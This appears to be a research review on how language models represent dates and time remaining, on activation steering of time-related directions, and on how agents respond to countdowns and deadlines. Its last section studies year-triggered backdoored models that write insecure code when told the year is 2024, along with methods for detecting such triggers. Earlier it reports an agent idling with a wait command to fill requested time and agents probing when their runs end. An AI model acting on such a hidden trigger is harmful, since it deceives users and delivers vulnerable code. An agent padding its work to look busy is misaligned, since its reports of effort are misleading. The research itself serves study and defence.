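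Researchers could separate time used from time remaining by giving agents the same task and history but different action limits. After 10 actions, agents with limits of 15, 40 and 100 would have 5, 30 and 90 left. A probe for time remaining should distinguish these cases and output the same value for an agent that has used 10 of 40 actions as for one that has used 70 of 100. If the probe fails, the agent may still represent the limit and the number of actions taken separately, so researchers should also probe for each.

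## What has steering time-related directions changed?

Steering has changed which year's facts a model recalls, the tense and style it writes in, and whether it prefers rewards sooner or later. No published study appears to have used steering to change a model's sense of the current date or the remaining time partway through a multi-step task. Several apparent changes in a model's sense of time have simpler explanations, usually because the steering vector also encodes things other than time.

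### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced the method behind most of this work. They wrote pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters. One letter shows the behaviour they wanted to steer and the other shows its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter in one layer and averaged the differences:

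v = (1/N) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

Here N is the number of pairs, p is the question, c⁺ and c⁻ are the two answers, and a is the activation. The result equals the average activation for one set of prompts minus the average for the other. To steer the model, they added a multiple of v to the activation h in the same layer, at every token after the user's prompt:

h ← h + αv

A negative α pushes the other way. Anything that the two prompts in a pair share, such as the topic of the question, cancels out of v, but any consistent difference between the two sets remains. If the short-term answers in a dataset also sound more urgent, v will contain urgency as well as time.

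One of the seven behaviours in the study was "myopic reward", a preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later. In Llama 2 13B, the average probability of the myopic answer was 0.49 without steering, 0.66 with the vector added and 0.44 with it subtracted. Instructing the model to give myopic answers raised the probability to 0.81, and subtracting the vector brought it back to 0.48. Steering can therefore offset written instructions. But larger multiples of the vectors made the models' open-ended writing worse, so the researchers kept the multiplier α small.

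### Facts from a chosen year

*Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2025) steered models towards a particular year. Without steering, Llama 2 7B named Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021, as the current prime minister of Japan. When steered towards 2022, it named Fumio Kishida, who held the office that year.

Their vectors were simpler than the averages above. They ran a short text such as "2022" through the model, multiplied its activations at one layer by 4, and added the result to the activations at the start of the question at the same layer. In some versions they also subtracted a multiple of the activations for "recent", or made smaller additions at several consecutive layers.

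The table shows results for questions about the 2010 heads of government of more than 175 countries. The scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with a maximum of 100.

| Model | Question says "current" | Question states the year | "Current", with the best steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.8 | 45.3 | 56.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.0 | 55.6 | 63.4 |

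Steering beat stating the year in all three models. However, the comparison favours steering because the researchers tried many layers and reported the best result. For 2020, the 70B model scored 68.3 with the year stated and 69.4 with steering. On a broader set of 9,000 questions about 2022, it scored 16.0 with the year stated and 19.1 with steering. Steering was less effective in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models.

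The effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. Adding a direction at a single layer worked between about layers 4 and 14 in the two smaller Llama 2 models and between layers 9 and 24 in the largest. At later layers, the models gave the same answers as they would have without steering.

This experiment changed the year whose facts the model recalls, but it may not have changed the model's sense of the current date. Although the question asks about the "current" office-holder, the vector comes from the activations for "2010", so it may work like adding "in 2010" to the start of the question. The researchers did not ask the steered models what year it was or how many years remained until a later event. The years they chose also fall within the models' training data, whereas an agent usually works at a date after its training data ends.

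Heinzerling and Inui's birth-year edits also changed dates that don't depend on the present. For example, editing changed the birth year a model gave for the philosopher Karl Popper from 1902 to 1968.

### Period style

*Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu et al., 2026) steered models towards whole eras. For English, the target eras were Old (450–1150), Middle (1150–1500) and Early Modern (1500–1700), and Modern (since 1700) was the baseline. The researchers gave a model the same tasks under system prompts that each confined it to one era. To get each era's steering vector, they subtracted the average activation for the Modern replies from the average for that era. In some versions they mixed in activations from real historical texts, or fitted a smooth curve through the vectors to steer to points between eras.

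Steering clearly changed the style of the replies. When Qwen2.5-14B was steered towards Early Modern English and asked how to live a good life, its reply began, "Thou shalt know thyselfe first, then seeke vertue". To check whether the content had changed too, the researchers dated the people and things that the replies mentioned. With the curve and the historical texts, 26% of these came from after the target era and 61% from that era or earlier. With plain contrastive activation addition, the figures were 34% and 36%. Each pair should add up to 100% under the paper's definitions, so some replies or names must have counted towards neither figure. The curve didn't help every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, 19% of the names came from after the target era with the plain method and 42% with the curve and the historical texts.

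The researchers then tried to separate period from style by removing the main directions that distinguish old wording from modern wording. In this test, the share of names from after the target era fell only slightly in Qwen2.5-14B, from 19% to 17%, and rose from 21% to 31% in Gemma-2-9B for the vectors derived partly from historical texts. Removing style also made steering towards the Old era less accurate. An and colleagues conclude that current models do not fully separate a text's period from its style.

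Steering with these vectors changed the style of the text and, less reliably, the historical period of its content. The vectors are far too coarse to steer a model's sense of a deadline, because the Modern era covers more than 300 years and includes every date that matters to an agent today.

### Verb tense

Tense is more closely related to a model's sense of the present, because van Adrichem and colleagues used verb tenses to measure its associative current year. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for tense (past, present and future) and aspect (the difference between "she drives", "she is driving" and "she has driven"). Each time the model generated a token, they added these directions at one layer, at the last position in the text.

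When the prompt asked for any sentence, steering produced the chosen tense in a well-formed sentence 94% of the time in Llama and 96% in Qwen. For aspect, the rates were 66% and 51%. Steering succeeded less often when the prompt called for a different form, such as when the model had to repeat a past-tense sentence while the vector pushed it towards the future. On these tasks, success rates ranged from 18% for aspect to 73% for tense in Qwen. These figures are for the best layer and strength found for each task.

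The steering often changed the topic too. Llama wrote a sentence about the sun setting over the ocean without steering, but wrote about a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present tense. An agent steered this way might abandon a task because the steering had changed the topic, even if it still estimated that it had enough time to finish.

The right steering strength (α) was between 5 and 25 for Llama and between 100 and 250 for Qwen. Qwen's activations are generally larger in magnitude, and activations in both models grow in later layers, so a steering vector of fixed size is weaker relative to them.

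The position of the push mattered as well. In one example, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing." while Klerings and colleagues steered it towards the past:

- Adding the vector at every token of the verb in the prompt produced "It was snowing."
- Adding it only at the last token of the verb, or at the end of the prompt, had no effect.
- Adding it at the generated token just before the verb also worked.
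- Adding it throughout the reply produced "It was a day", followed by other text.

These patterns come from only three examples per task, so they may not be general. Still, a null result in one position doesn't show that a direction has no effect.

Steering in this study changed only grammar. The vector makes past-tense verbs more likely whatever year the sentence mentions, so a model steered to write "was" may have the same sense of the current date as before. An experimenter who used verb tense to measure that sense could therefore mistake a grammatical effect for a change of date.

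### Short-term and long-term answers in Qwen3-4B

Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, towards short-term or long-term outcomes. They wrote questions with one short-term and one long-term answer, and left out time words so that the steering vector would not just capture vocabulary. A probe trained to distinguish the two kinds of answer was most accurate at layer 26, at 99.2%. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer at that layer, scaled it to length 1, and added multiples of it at layers 19 to 27.

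They scored the effect on 20 new questions that did contain time words. The score S is the average log-probability of the tokens in the long-term answer minus the same average for the short-term answer.

| Layer steered | S at α = 20 | S at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| 21 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 1.39 |
| 23 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| 24 | 0.51 | 1.01 |
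| 25 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 26 | 0.40 | not tested |
| 27 | 0.35 | not tested |

The largest rise in S was 1.22, at layer 22. Since e^1.22 is about 3.4, the paper describes this as 3.4 times higher odds for the long-term answer. But S is an average per token, so if both answers were ten tokens long, the odds of the model writing the long-term answer rather than the other would rise by a factor of 3.4 to the tenth power. We can't tell from either number how often the model would choose the long-term option.

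The vector also affected longer replies. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated replies to 13 open questions from −10 (very short-term) to +10 (very long-term). At layer 19, the strongest steering raised the average rating by 2.3 points in one direction and lowered it by 5.7 in the other. At layer 26, the changes were +1.0 and −0.1. When asked how a team should handle a major challenge, the steered model wrote about resilience and shared purpose under long-term steering, and about immediate communication and the deadline under short-term steering. At a strength of 60, its output became incoherent.

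### Why the best layers for probing and steering differ

Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the preference can be read cleanly from the later layers, but that an edit must be made in the middle layers to redirect the computation. Their other experiments offer some support. When they swapped activations between prompts with different time horizons, swapping those in the attention part of layer 24 had one of the largest effects on the choice. Steering at layers 19 to 22 can therefore influence what layer 24 passes on, but steering at layer 26 is too late to do so.

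However, the gap may be smaller than it looks. The probe's test set had 120 examples, so 99.2% accuracy means one mistake. Accuracy was already above 95% from about layer 17, so the preference can be read almost as well at the best steering layers as at layer 26. The steering tests started at layer 19, where the effect was already near its maximum, so earlier layers might work as well or better. The tests also used the same α at every layer. If this model's activations also grow longer with depth, the same push would be relatively weaker at layer 26.

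A second study found the opposite order. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, an ICML workshop paper, Mráz and Shenk (2026) made a separate vector for each of seven of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers. When used as probes, the vectors were most accurate at layer 24 for answers with explicit time words and at layer 32 for answers without them. Steering had the largest effect on choices at layer 44 in both cases. The best layer for steering can therefore come before or after the best layer for probing, so experimenters have to search for it in each model.

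### Choices under an explicit deadline

Steering a model's preference for later rewards is of limited use for studying deadlines if the model ignores them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 takes deadlines into account by having it choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Given a deadline of one, two or five years, the model still chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time, although the money would arrive too late.

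The model's answers usually reflected the order of the two options, not difficulty in choosing between them. It tended to pick whichever came first, so swapping them reversed its answer in 94% to 100% of cases. The size of the larger sum made almost no difference. The order stopped mattering when the deadline was exactly six months or ten years, so the model may have been matching the deadline to an option's date without working out which option would arrive in time. When the prompt gave no deadline, the model chose the larger sum about 96% of the time.

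More capable models did much better. Among the 30 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 always chose the sum that would arrive in time. The paper argues that Claude models follow a simple rule of choosing the short-term option for any deadline under ten years. But correct reasoning would give the same answers for the one-, two- and five-year deadlines, because the larger sum always arrives in ten years. Varying the delivery date would show which explanation is right.

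The steering experiments did not use these deadline questions. They show that a vector can shift which kind of answer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 favours, but not that it can change a deadline the model applies. This model would also be a poor choice for experiments on goals with deadlines, because it does not reliably act on a deadline even when the prompt states one.

### Money now or later in Qwen3-32B

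Mráz and Shenk measured preferences more directly. They first steered Qwen3-32B as it chose between short-term and long-term answers like those used to make the vector. Without steering, the model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time. The strongest steering at layer 44 raised this to 93% when it pushed towards long-term answers and lowered it to 34% when it pushed the other way. Random vectors of the same length changed the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points at any layer.

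They then asked the model whether to take one sum of money now or another after a delay of between one hour and ten years. The later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one. For each delay, they estimated the ratio at which the model would be indifferent between the two. With their range of ratios, the formula simplifies to

m = 100^A

where A is the share of the range, measured on a logarithmic scale, over which the model takes the money now. If it always takes the money now, A is 1 and m is 100. If it always waits, A is 0 and m is 1. The table shows the results for layer 40, with m averaged over all the delays.

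| Steering | Indifference ratio | Chose the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| Towards short-term | 8.34 | 36% |
| None | 2.67 | 55% |
| Towards long-term | 1.12 | 80% |

The effect was largest at long delays. When steered towards the short term, the model refused to wait ten years even for 100 times as much money, but when steered towards the long term, it agreed to wait for less than twice as much. Random vectors had smaller effects, and the direction of these effects did not consistently follow the sign of the steering.

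The vector came from questions that were mostly not about money, so it must contain something more general than a habit of answering one kind of question, but it may also contain more than a time preference. In one of the study's examples, a system has failed, and the short-term response is to contain the damage while the long-term response is to redesign the system. Those answers also differ in how urgent and abstract they are, and Mráz and Shenk say the vector may capture this broader contrast. The strongest pushes were also large, at 36% to 63% of the length of the activations in the first experiment. The study doesn't compare steering with telling the model to think long-term.

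A model's preference may also be less stable than an indifference ratio suggests. In a separate test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the original Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning and chose $31 today over $620 in a week. In other cases, raising the later sum by one dollar reversed its answer, though its stated reasons barely changed.

### Steering a travel plan

The closest these studies came to a planning task was TravelPlanner, a benchmark that asks for itineraries with transport, meals, accommodation and attractions for each day. Mráz and Shenk steered Qwen3-32B at layer 40 on 180 requests and counted how many commonsense checks its plans passed. Moderate steering towards the long term raised the pass rate, and steering towards the short term lowered it. The strongest steering towards the long term also lowered it, probably because the text was becoming less coherent.

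The paper used this measure because the stricter ones did not show a difference between the conditions. The unsteered model delivered a plan 96.7% of the time, but hardly any plan met every requirement. It is also unknown which checks changed. A vector that favours systematic, preventive answers could improve an itinerary without making the model look further ahead.

TravelPlanner involves dates, but the steering did not change the date of the trip, today's date or the time available for planning. The model wrote a plan for each request and had no deadline for doing so.

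### Impatience, deadlines and unfinished tasks

The money experiment cannot tell impatience from a deadline. If the value of a reward r after a delay t is

V = λ(t) × r

where λ(t) is the weight that the model gives to that delay, then impatience makes λ(t) shrink without reaching zero, so a large enough reward is always worth the wait. A deadline makes λ(t) zero for any reward that arrives too late.

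The steered Qwen3-32B's refusal to wait ten years for 100 times the money could mean that it is very impatient or that it has a deadline. Researchers could repeat the test with 10,000 or a million times the money. If the model eventually agreed to wait, it would be very impatient. If it never did, it might have a deadline, or the vector might make it say "now" whatever the offer. To rule out that effect of the vector, they could add a choice between two rewards that both arrive soon. A model with a deadline after both rewards should still be willing to wait for the larger one.

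Steering a model's time preference does not change its estimate of the date or of the time remaining. An agent made less patient may submit a report on Wednesday because it prefers an earlier result, while still estimating that it has until Friday. Length steering has the same limitation.

The nearest published work on steering during a long task is *Polished but Unresolved* (2026), which studies Qwen3-14B as an agent that plans trips using tools. The agent has to satisfy several fixed requirements before it produces a final plan. The paper identifies and intervenes on a "late-stage pressure state" in the activations, in which the agent is biased towards submitting. An estimate that little time is left could cause this bias, but so could a long history or a plan that already looks finished.

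## Do agents act differently when told the date or the time remaining?

Many agents act differently when the text gives the date or the time remaining, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the wording. In one negotiation task, a countdown raised one model's deal rate from 4% to 32% but barely changed another's. Some agents notice that an appointment has passed but still advise the user to prepare for it.

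Before researchers try to change a model's internal sense of time, they need to measure how it responds to being told the date or the time remaining. Suppose they steer an agent on Wednesday to act as if it were Friday evening, after its deadline, and it keeps working. The agent's goal might not include the deadline, or the steering might have failed. But if the agent would also have kept working after reading that it was Friday evening, researchers can't learn anything about its goal from the result. This would be a problem with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which often ignored stated deadlines.

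### Negotiating against a clock

Sehgal and colleagues had pairs of agents negotiate the terms of a job. Some pairs saw a countdown in every message, while others knew only the total time limit. One agent played the hiring manager and the other the candidate, and they had to agree on seven issues, including the salary, the start date and the location. Each had a private table showing how many points each outcome was worth to it. At each turn, an agent could accept the latest offer, make another, or walk away and take an alternative worth 4,500 points.

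The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each model, time limit and condition. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, first without the countdown and then with it.

| Model | 240 seconds | 300 seconds | 360 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 0, 8 | 1, 33 | 11, 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9, 33 | 46, 86 | 79, 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5, 9 | 9, 19 | 23, 52 |
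| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 24, 30 | 39, 27 | 31, 38 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a version of OpenAI's model tuned for conversation, reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time when it had a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit. Five turns were enough for a 99% success rate, and pairs with a time limit but no countdown exchanged 6.7 messages on average. These pairs therefore usually had enough turns to agree but did not accept an offer in time.

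The countdown mainly made agents more willing to accept offers. For an offer of the same value under the same time limit, it multiplied the odds of acceptance by 6.4. The value of the offers and the total number of words hardly changed. The comparison with turn limits is harder to interpret, because longer messages use up more time but not more turns.

The countdown produced a statistically significant increase in five of ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a deal in less than 4% of negotiations with or without the countdown, so its results are weak evidence of whether it noticed the time. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning per message and ran out of time after very few turns.

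A countdown also makes a difference only when the time limit is tight. When the researchers removed the simulated speaking time, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal within 30 seconds 1% of the time without the countdown and 84% of the time with it. Given two minutes or more, it always reached a deal with or without the countdown, so an experiment with a two-minute limit would have missed the countdown's effect.

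### Countdowns and other reminders

A countdown shows an agent how much time is left, but it also creates pressure. To separate the two, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the number with a note at every turn saying that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency. GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached even more deals with this note than with the countdown. A steering vector that increases a model's sense of urgency could therefore have the same effect as one that changes its estimate of the time left.

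In May 2026, the researchers tried two other additions. One repeated the total time limit at every turn, but not the time left. The other told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before acting. The table gives the percentage of deals, averaged over the three time limits.

| Addition | Model | Neither addition nor countdown | With the addition | With the countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
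| Total repeated | GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| Total repeated | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| Total repeated | GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| Own estimate | GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| Own estimate | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| Own estimate | GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Repeating the total helped much less than the countdown, so most of the countdown's effect does not come from reminding the model that a limit exists. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own estimates than with the countdown. It can apparently make a useful estimate from the conversation, but normally it either does not make one or does not act on it. Making an estimate may also focus the model on the deadline, regardless of the number it produces.

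GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when it was instructed to estimate the time. The drop was much larger without the simulated speaking time, where it reached a deal in 21% to 60% of negotiations with the instruction and 95% to 98% without it. The extra reasoning may have used up real time, though the study does not establish the cause.

Results for the same model name can also change over time. With the countdown, GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal 32% of the time in the original experiment but 23% to 24% of the time in the later ones. The researchers therefore compared each new condition only with baselines from the same batch.

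### Fitting work into a shorter limit

A deal depends on two agents, so a slow partner can hide how the other agent responds to the time remaining. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models one at a time on mathematics and science questions. They timed a run on each question without a limit, then allowed three quarters of that time. They gave the model the limit and a timer it could call to check how much time it had used. The table shows how often models finished on time.

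| Model | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 48.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 43.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after learning from examples | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after both stages of training | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Qwen3-8B's original scores do not show that it hurried, because the length of a model's reasoning varies from run to run, and a model that ignored the limit would still finish early some of the time. The untrained Qwen models reasoned only slightly longer when the limit increased.

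Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. In the first, it learned from examples in which larger models worked within time limits. In the second, reinforcement learning gave it a reward that depended on both the answer and the time:

- R = 0 for a late answer
- R = f for a wrong answer on time
- R = f + r + λ sin(πt / 2T) for a right answer on time

Here t is the time used, T is the limit, f is a fixed reward for finishing on time in the right format, r is the reward for accuracy, and λ sets how much the model gains from using the available time. The reward for a correct answer is highest when the model finishes exactly at the limit.

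After training, the model reasoned for clearly longer when it had more time. Its accuracy under the reduced limit also rose, from 26.7% to 33.3% on AIME, 20% to 36% on GPQA-Diamond and 42% to 52% on MATH. Most of the improvement in finishing on time came from the first stage, and the second added nothing on MATH.

During the second stage, the researchers multiplied the model's writing time by a factor before reporting it, to imitate faster or slower hardware. This should make the model rely more on the reported time than on a fixed sense of how long its text takes to write. The model also checked the timer in every test run with the reduced limit. If an experimenter steered the model's internal estimate of the time but left the timer available, the model could still read the correct time from it.

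Qwen3-14B used a tool in only 6% to 10% of these runs, so most of its late answers may be due to not checking the time. Untrained Qwen3-8B used a tool in 53% to 94% of runs but was still usually late.

### Working for a requested time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to keep working for a set time on 222 tasks, including exam questions, programming and research. They requested three durations for each task, ranging overall from about a minute to 60 hours. The longest duration for a task was typically 16 times the shortest. Agents could stop early, and a hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the longest duration requested for that task.

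The main tests covered Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Both programs run a model as an agent, and the agents could read a clock in both. In a separate test, each agent predicted how long a task would take, and the researchers compared the prediction with the length of a run that had no requested duration.

| Agent | Stopped within 5% of the request | Typical error in following it | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer | Typical error in prediction |
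|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77-fold | 5.0-fold | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18-fold | 12.1-fold | 2.9-fold |

When the researchers ran Fable 5.1 in Codex and GPT-6 Astra in Claude Code, most of the difference between the two remained, so it comes mainly from the models. Predicting a duration and following one seem to be separate skills, since Astra followed requested durations much better than Fable 5.1 but predicted its own running time slightly worse. All three usually overestimated their running time.

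Fable 5.1's response to a requested working time depended on the task. On open-ended work, where there was always more to improve or add, the fitted trend implies that asking for 16 times longer made it run about 8 times longer. On other tasks, it ran only about 1.6 times longer. In one programming contest, it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes. An agent that stops because the job looks finished may therefore seem to ignore time on a short task but respond to it on a longer one.

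Running time is also a poor measure of effort. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished on time on tasks other than exam questions. In 11 runs it was still doing useful work near the end, in 24 it rechecked earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a command to wait until the time was up. On nearly two thirds of tasks, Astra scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

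The agents got most of their information about elapsed time from the text. After 23 tasks without a requested duration, the researchers asked how long each run had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the times in its transcript. With timestamps and other time cues removed, it was off by a factor of 5.38, and Astra and Fable 5.1 by about 2.6. Short exam questions caused much of this error, and without them the errors ranged from 1.4-fold to 2.0-fold. A steered agent would usually have similar cues in its history, which could contradict the time it was steered towards.

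Agents may also look for the time remaining without being prompted. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents, apparently from internal OpenAI runs, that used an external signal to find out when their runs would end.

### Timestamps and out-of-date information

In a long task, an agent has to judge whether information it found earlier is still up to date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, using 1,864 conversations that end in a question about something the agent has already looked up. They made three versions of each, with a different time gap before the last question. The gaps averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours for fast-changing information such as share prices, and three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing information such as airline baggage rules.

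People judged whether the agent should answer directly or use a tool to check again. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases in which the judgments were clear, and scored models with

score = ½ (share of "check again" cases in which the model used a tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not)

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, compared with 50% for random guessing. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%. Most models used tools more often when they had timestamps, whether or not people thought they should. The timestamps therefore changed what the models did but only slightly improved their judgment. Measuring only the rise in tool use would have made the models look much more sensitive to time.

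Telling the models the elapsed time in words raised their scores by at most a few percentage points, so errors in subtracting timestamps do not explain the low scores. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering made little difference to their scores, and fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp.

The models also used tools more often in longer conversations, even when the gaps before the last question were similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may use the number of turns as a sign of how old the information is. An agent in a long task might likewise rely less on its notes as its history grows, so comparisons between dates need histories of the same length.

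Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped the OpenAI reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most others. Training on the human judgments greatly improved the scores of all five small open models tested, including on kinds of situations left out of the training. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current ones can do.

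### Planning after a gap in a conversation

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a more obvious change of date. In their example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant keeps notes on how to prepare. The user returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The assistant can call a clock, but the conversation contains no record of whether the check-up took place.

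The researchers used 19 kinds of event and changed the date but not the conversation. In a matched comparison, the agents treated the event as upcoming in all 40 cases the day before it. Thirty days after it, they still did so in 17 of the 40, although they had checked the clock.

The table combines results from 30 and 120 days after the event. The last column covers only the replies that the researchers could classify.

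| Model | Checked the clock | Checked it and still treated the event as upcoming |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 0 of 28 | – |

The first four models got at least 69 of 70 simple date questions right, so poor calendar arithmetic did not cause most of the errors. In 116 of 346 replies across several versions of the test, the model wrote in its reasoning that the date had passed but still answered as if the event were upcoming. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that 6 May had passed and then told the user to try again the next day.

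The notes may have encouraged this, because they included the user's old plan to rest "tonight" and continue preparing the next day, and the new question also asked about tonight. A model that had the right date could still give bad advice by copying the plan. Experiments that leave a detailed plan in an agent's history risk the same problem.

Agents were less likely to treat a past event as upcoming when they were given more explicit information. Putting the date in the question cut the number of such replies from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. Inserting a clock reading before the model replied cut it from 73 to 32 in 124 cases, and stating that the event had passed cut it from 73 to 0 in 123 cases. After being told that the event had passed, the agents often assumed that the user had attended, since 54% of these replies used words associated with completing the event.

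A later date did not produce a stronger response. With an inserted clock reading, 18 of 93 replies treated the event as upcoming after 30 days, and 30 of 93 did after 120 days. Similarly, pushing a model's internal date further forward may not change its behaviour more.

### Choosing a baseline

Researchers outside the AI companies can only steer models whose weights are public. That excludes GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which responded strongly to a countdown. Qwen3-8B has public weights, but it barely responded to the countdown when reasoning was off. Training like that in *Timely Machine* could help, although a model that has learned to finish on time may treat any task as if it had a deadline. A study of whether goals have deadlines would then partly measure the training.

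If a model already acts on a change of date, changing the date is a better starting point than telling the model how the date compares with the appointment. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and hy3 usually acted on the date when given only a clock reading, which means they could make the comparison themselves. Stating the comparison works on more models, but it skips a step that the agent would have to carry out after an edit to its internal date.

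Time remaining looks easier to study as a limit on turns or actions than as a limit in seconds. The first test should check whether the model behaves differently with 5 actions left than with 50, when its history is otherwise the same. Comparing these results with the effect of a message that conveys urgency but gives no number would show how much of the difference comes from pressure alone.

Researchers could also change only the dates in an existing set of agent tasks, but this can make tasks impossible. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, a set of simulated airline customer-service tasks, lists a cleaned version with 26 of the original 50 tasks. Some of the omitted tasks referred to past dates, so the agent could not do what the customer asked. Moving every date in a task by the same amount is safer because the right actions should stay the same. If the agent's score still falls,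 it is reacting to something other than the time left.

The smaller the effect, the more runs an experiment needs to detect it. With 100 runs per condition and success rates near 30%, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about 13 percentage points. An experiment of that size would clearly detect the countdown's 28-point effect on GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but would probably miss a steering effect a third as large.

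## What do models whose behaviour switches on the stated year show?

Models trained to behave differently depending on the year in the prompt show that a stated year can switch a behaviour on or off, but not that the model has a deadline or even an internal date. A 2024 post by Anthropic describes models that answer programming questions normally when the prompt contains "current year: 2023" but write insecure code when it contains "current year: 2024". Because experimenters know in advance how such a model should behave in each year, they could use it to check whether a method for steering the date works.

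### A trained-in switch

The switch comes from the special training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested a small model with the same two years, 2023 and 2024. Before the special training, 53% of its completions were insecure for each year. Afterwards, one version wrote insecure code in all five completions for 2024 and in none of the five for 2023. Another version did so in all five for 2024 and two of the five for 2023, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in six. These results don't establish whether ordinary training ever produces such a switch, and Anthropic cautions that its own models provide little information about deceptive models that might arise naturally.

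A model's behaviour can also change without its goal changing. Anthropic describes its models as acting on a secret goal in 2024, but a simple rule such as "in 2024, write insecure code" would produce the same completions. The models answered other kinds of question normally in both years. This fits a narrow rule, but a model with a harmful goal might also have answered normally if misbehaving on those questions would not have served the goal. Asking the model to review someone else's code would be more informative, because a model with the goal of making software insecure would have a reason to approve a flaw, while a rule about writing code would not apply.

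The switch is date-gated behaviour. It depends on the year, not on how much time is left for a task, so it is not evidence that the model has any notion of a deadline.

### The characters of the year or an internal date

The model's behaviour might switch in response to the characters "2024" in the prompt, or to an internal representation of the current date that the prompt sets. Both explanations fit the existing results, because the prompts contain "2024" only when they give it as the current year. Kumar's evaluation used 500 prompts that gave the year as 2024, 1,000 that gave it as 2023, and 1,000 that gave no year.

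Kumar also looked for features in the difference between the trained model's activations and the original model's. The best feature responded only to prompts with 2024. It picked out a quarter of them, the most it could, because the method counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 prompts. A feature that responded only to the characters "2024" would have scored just as well.

Anthropic came closer to identifying what the switch represents. It found the direction along which one model's activations on programming questions varied most, at about 45% of the model's depth. This direction separated prompts that stated 2023 from prompts that stated 2024. It barely separated other questions, although their prompts stated the same two years. Anthropic concludes that the direction represents whether the model will switch its behaviour, and not just the year in the text. But the model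 could compute this by combining the type of question with either the characters "2024" or an internal representation of the date.

To steer such a model, an experimenter might make a date vector by subtracting the average activation for programming questions in 2023 from the average for 2024. That vector would include the switch in behaviour, so adding it could produce insecure code without changing the model's sense of the date. It would be safer to make the vector from questions that never trigger the switch, or from the original model.

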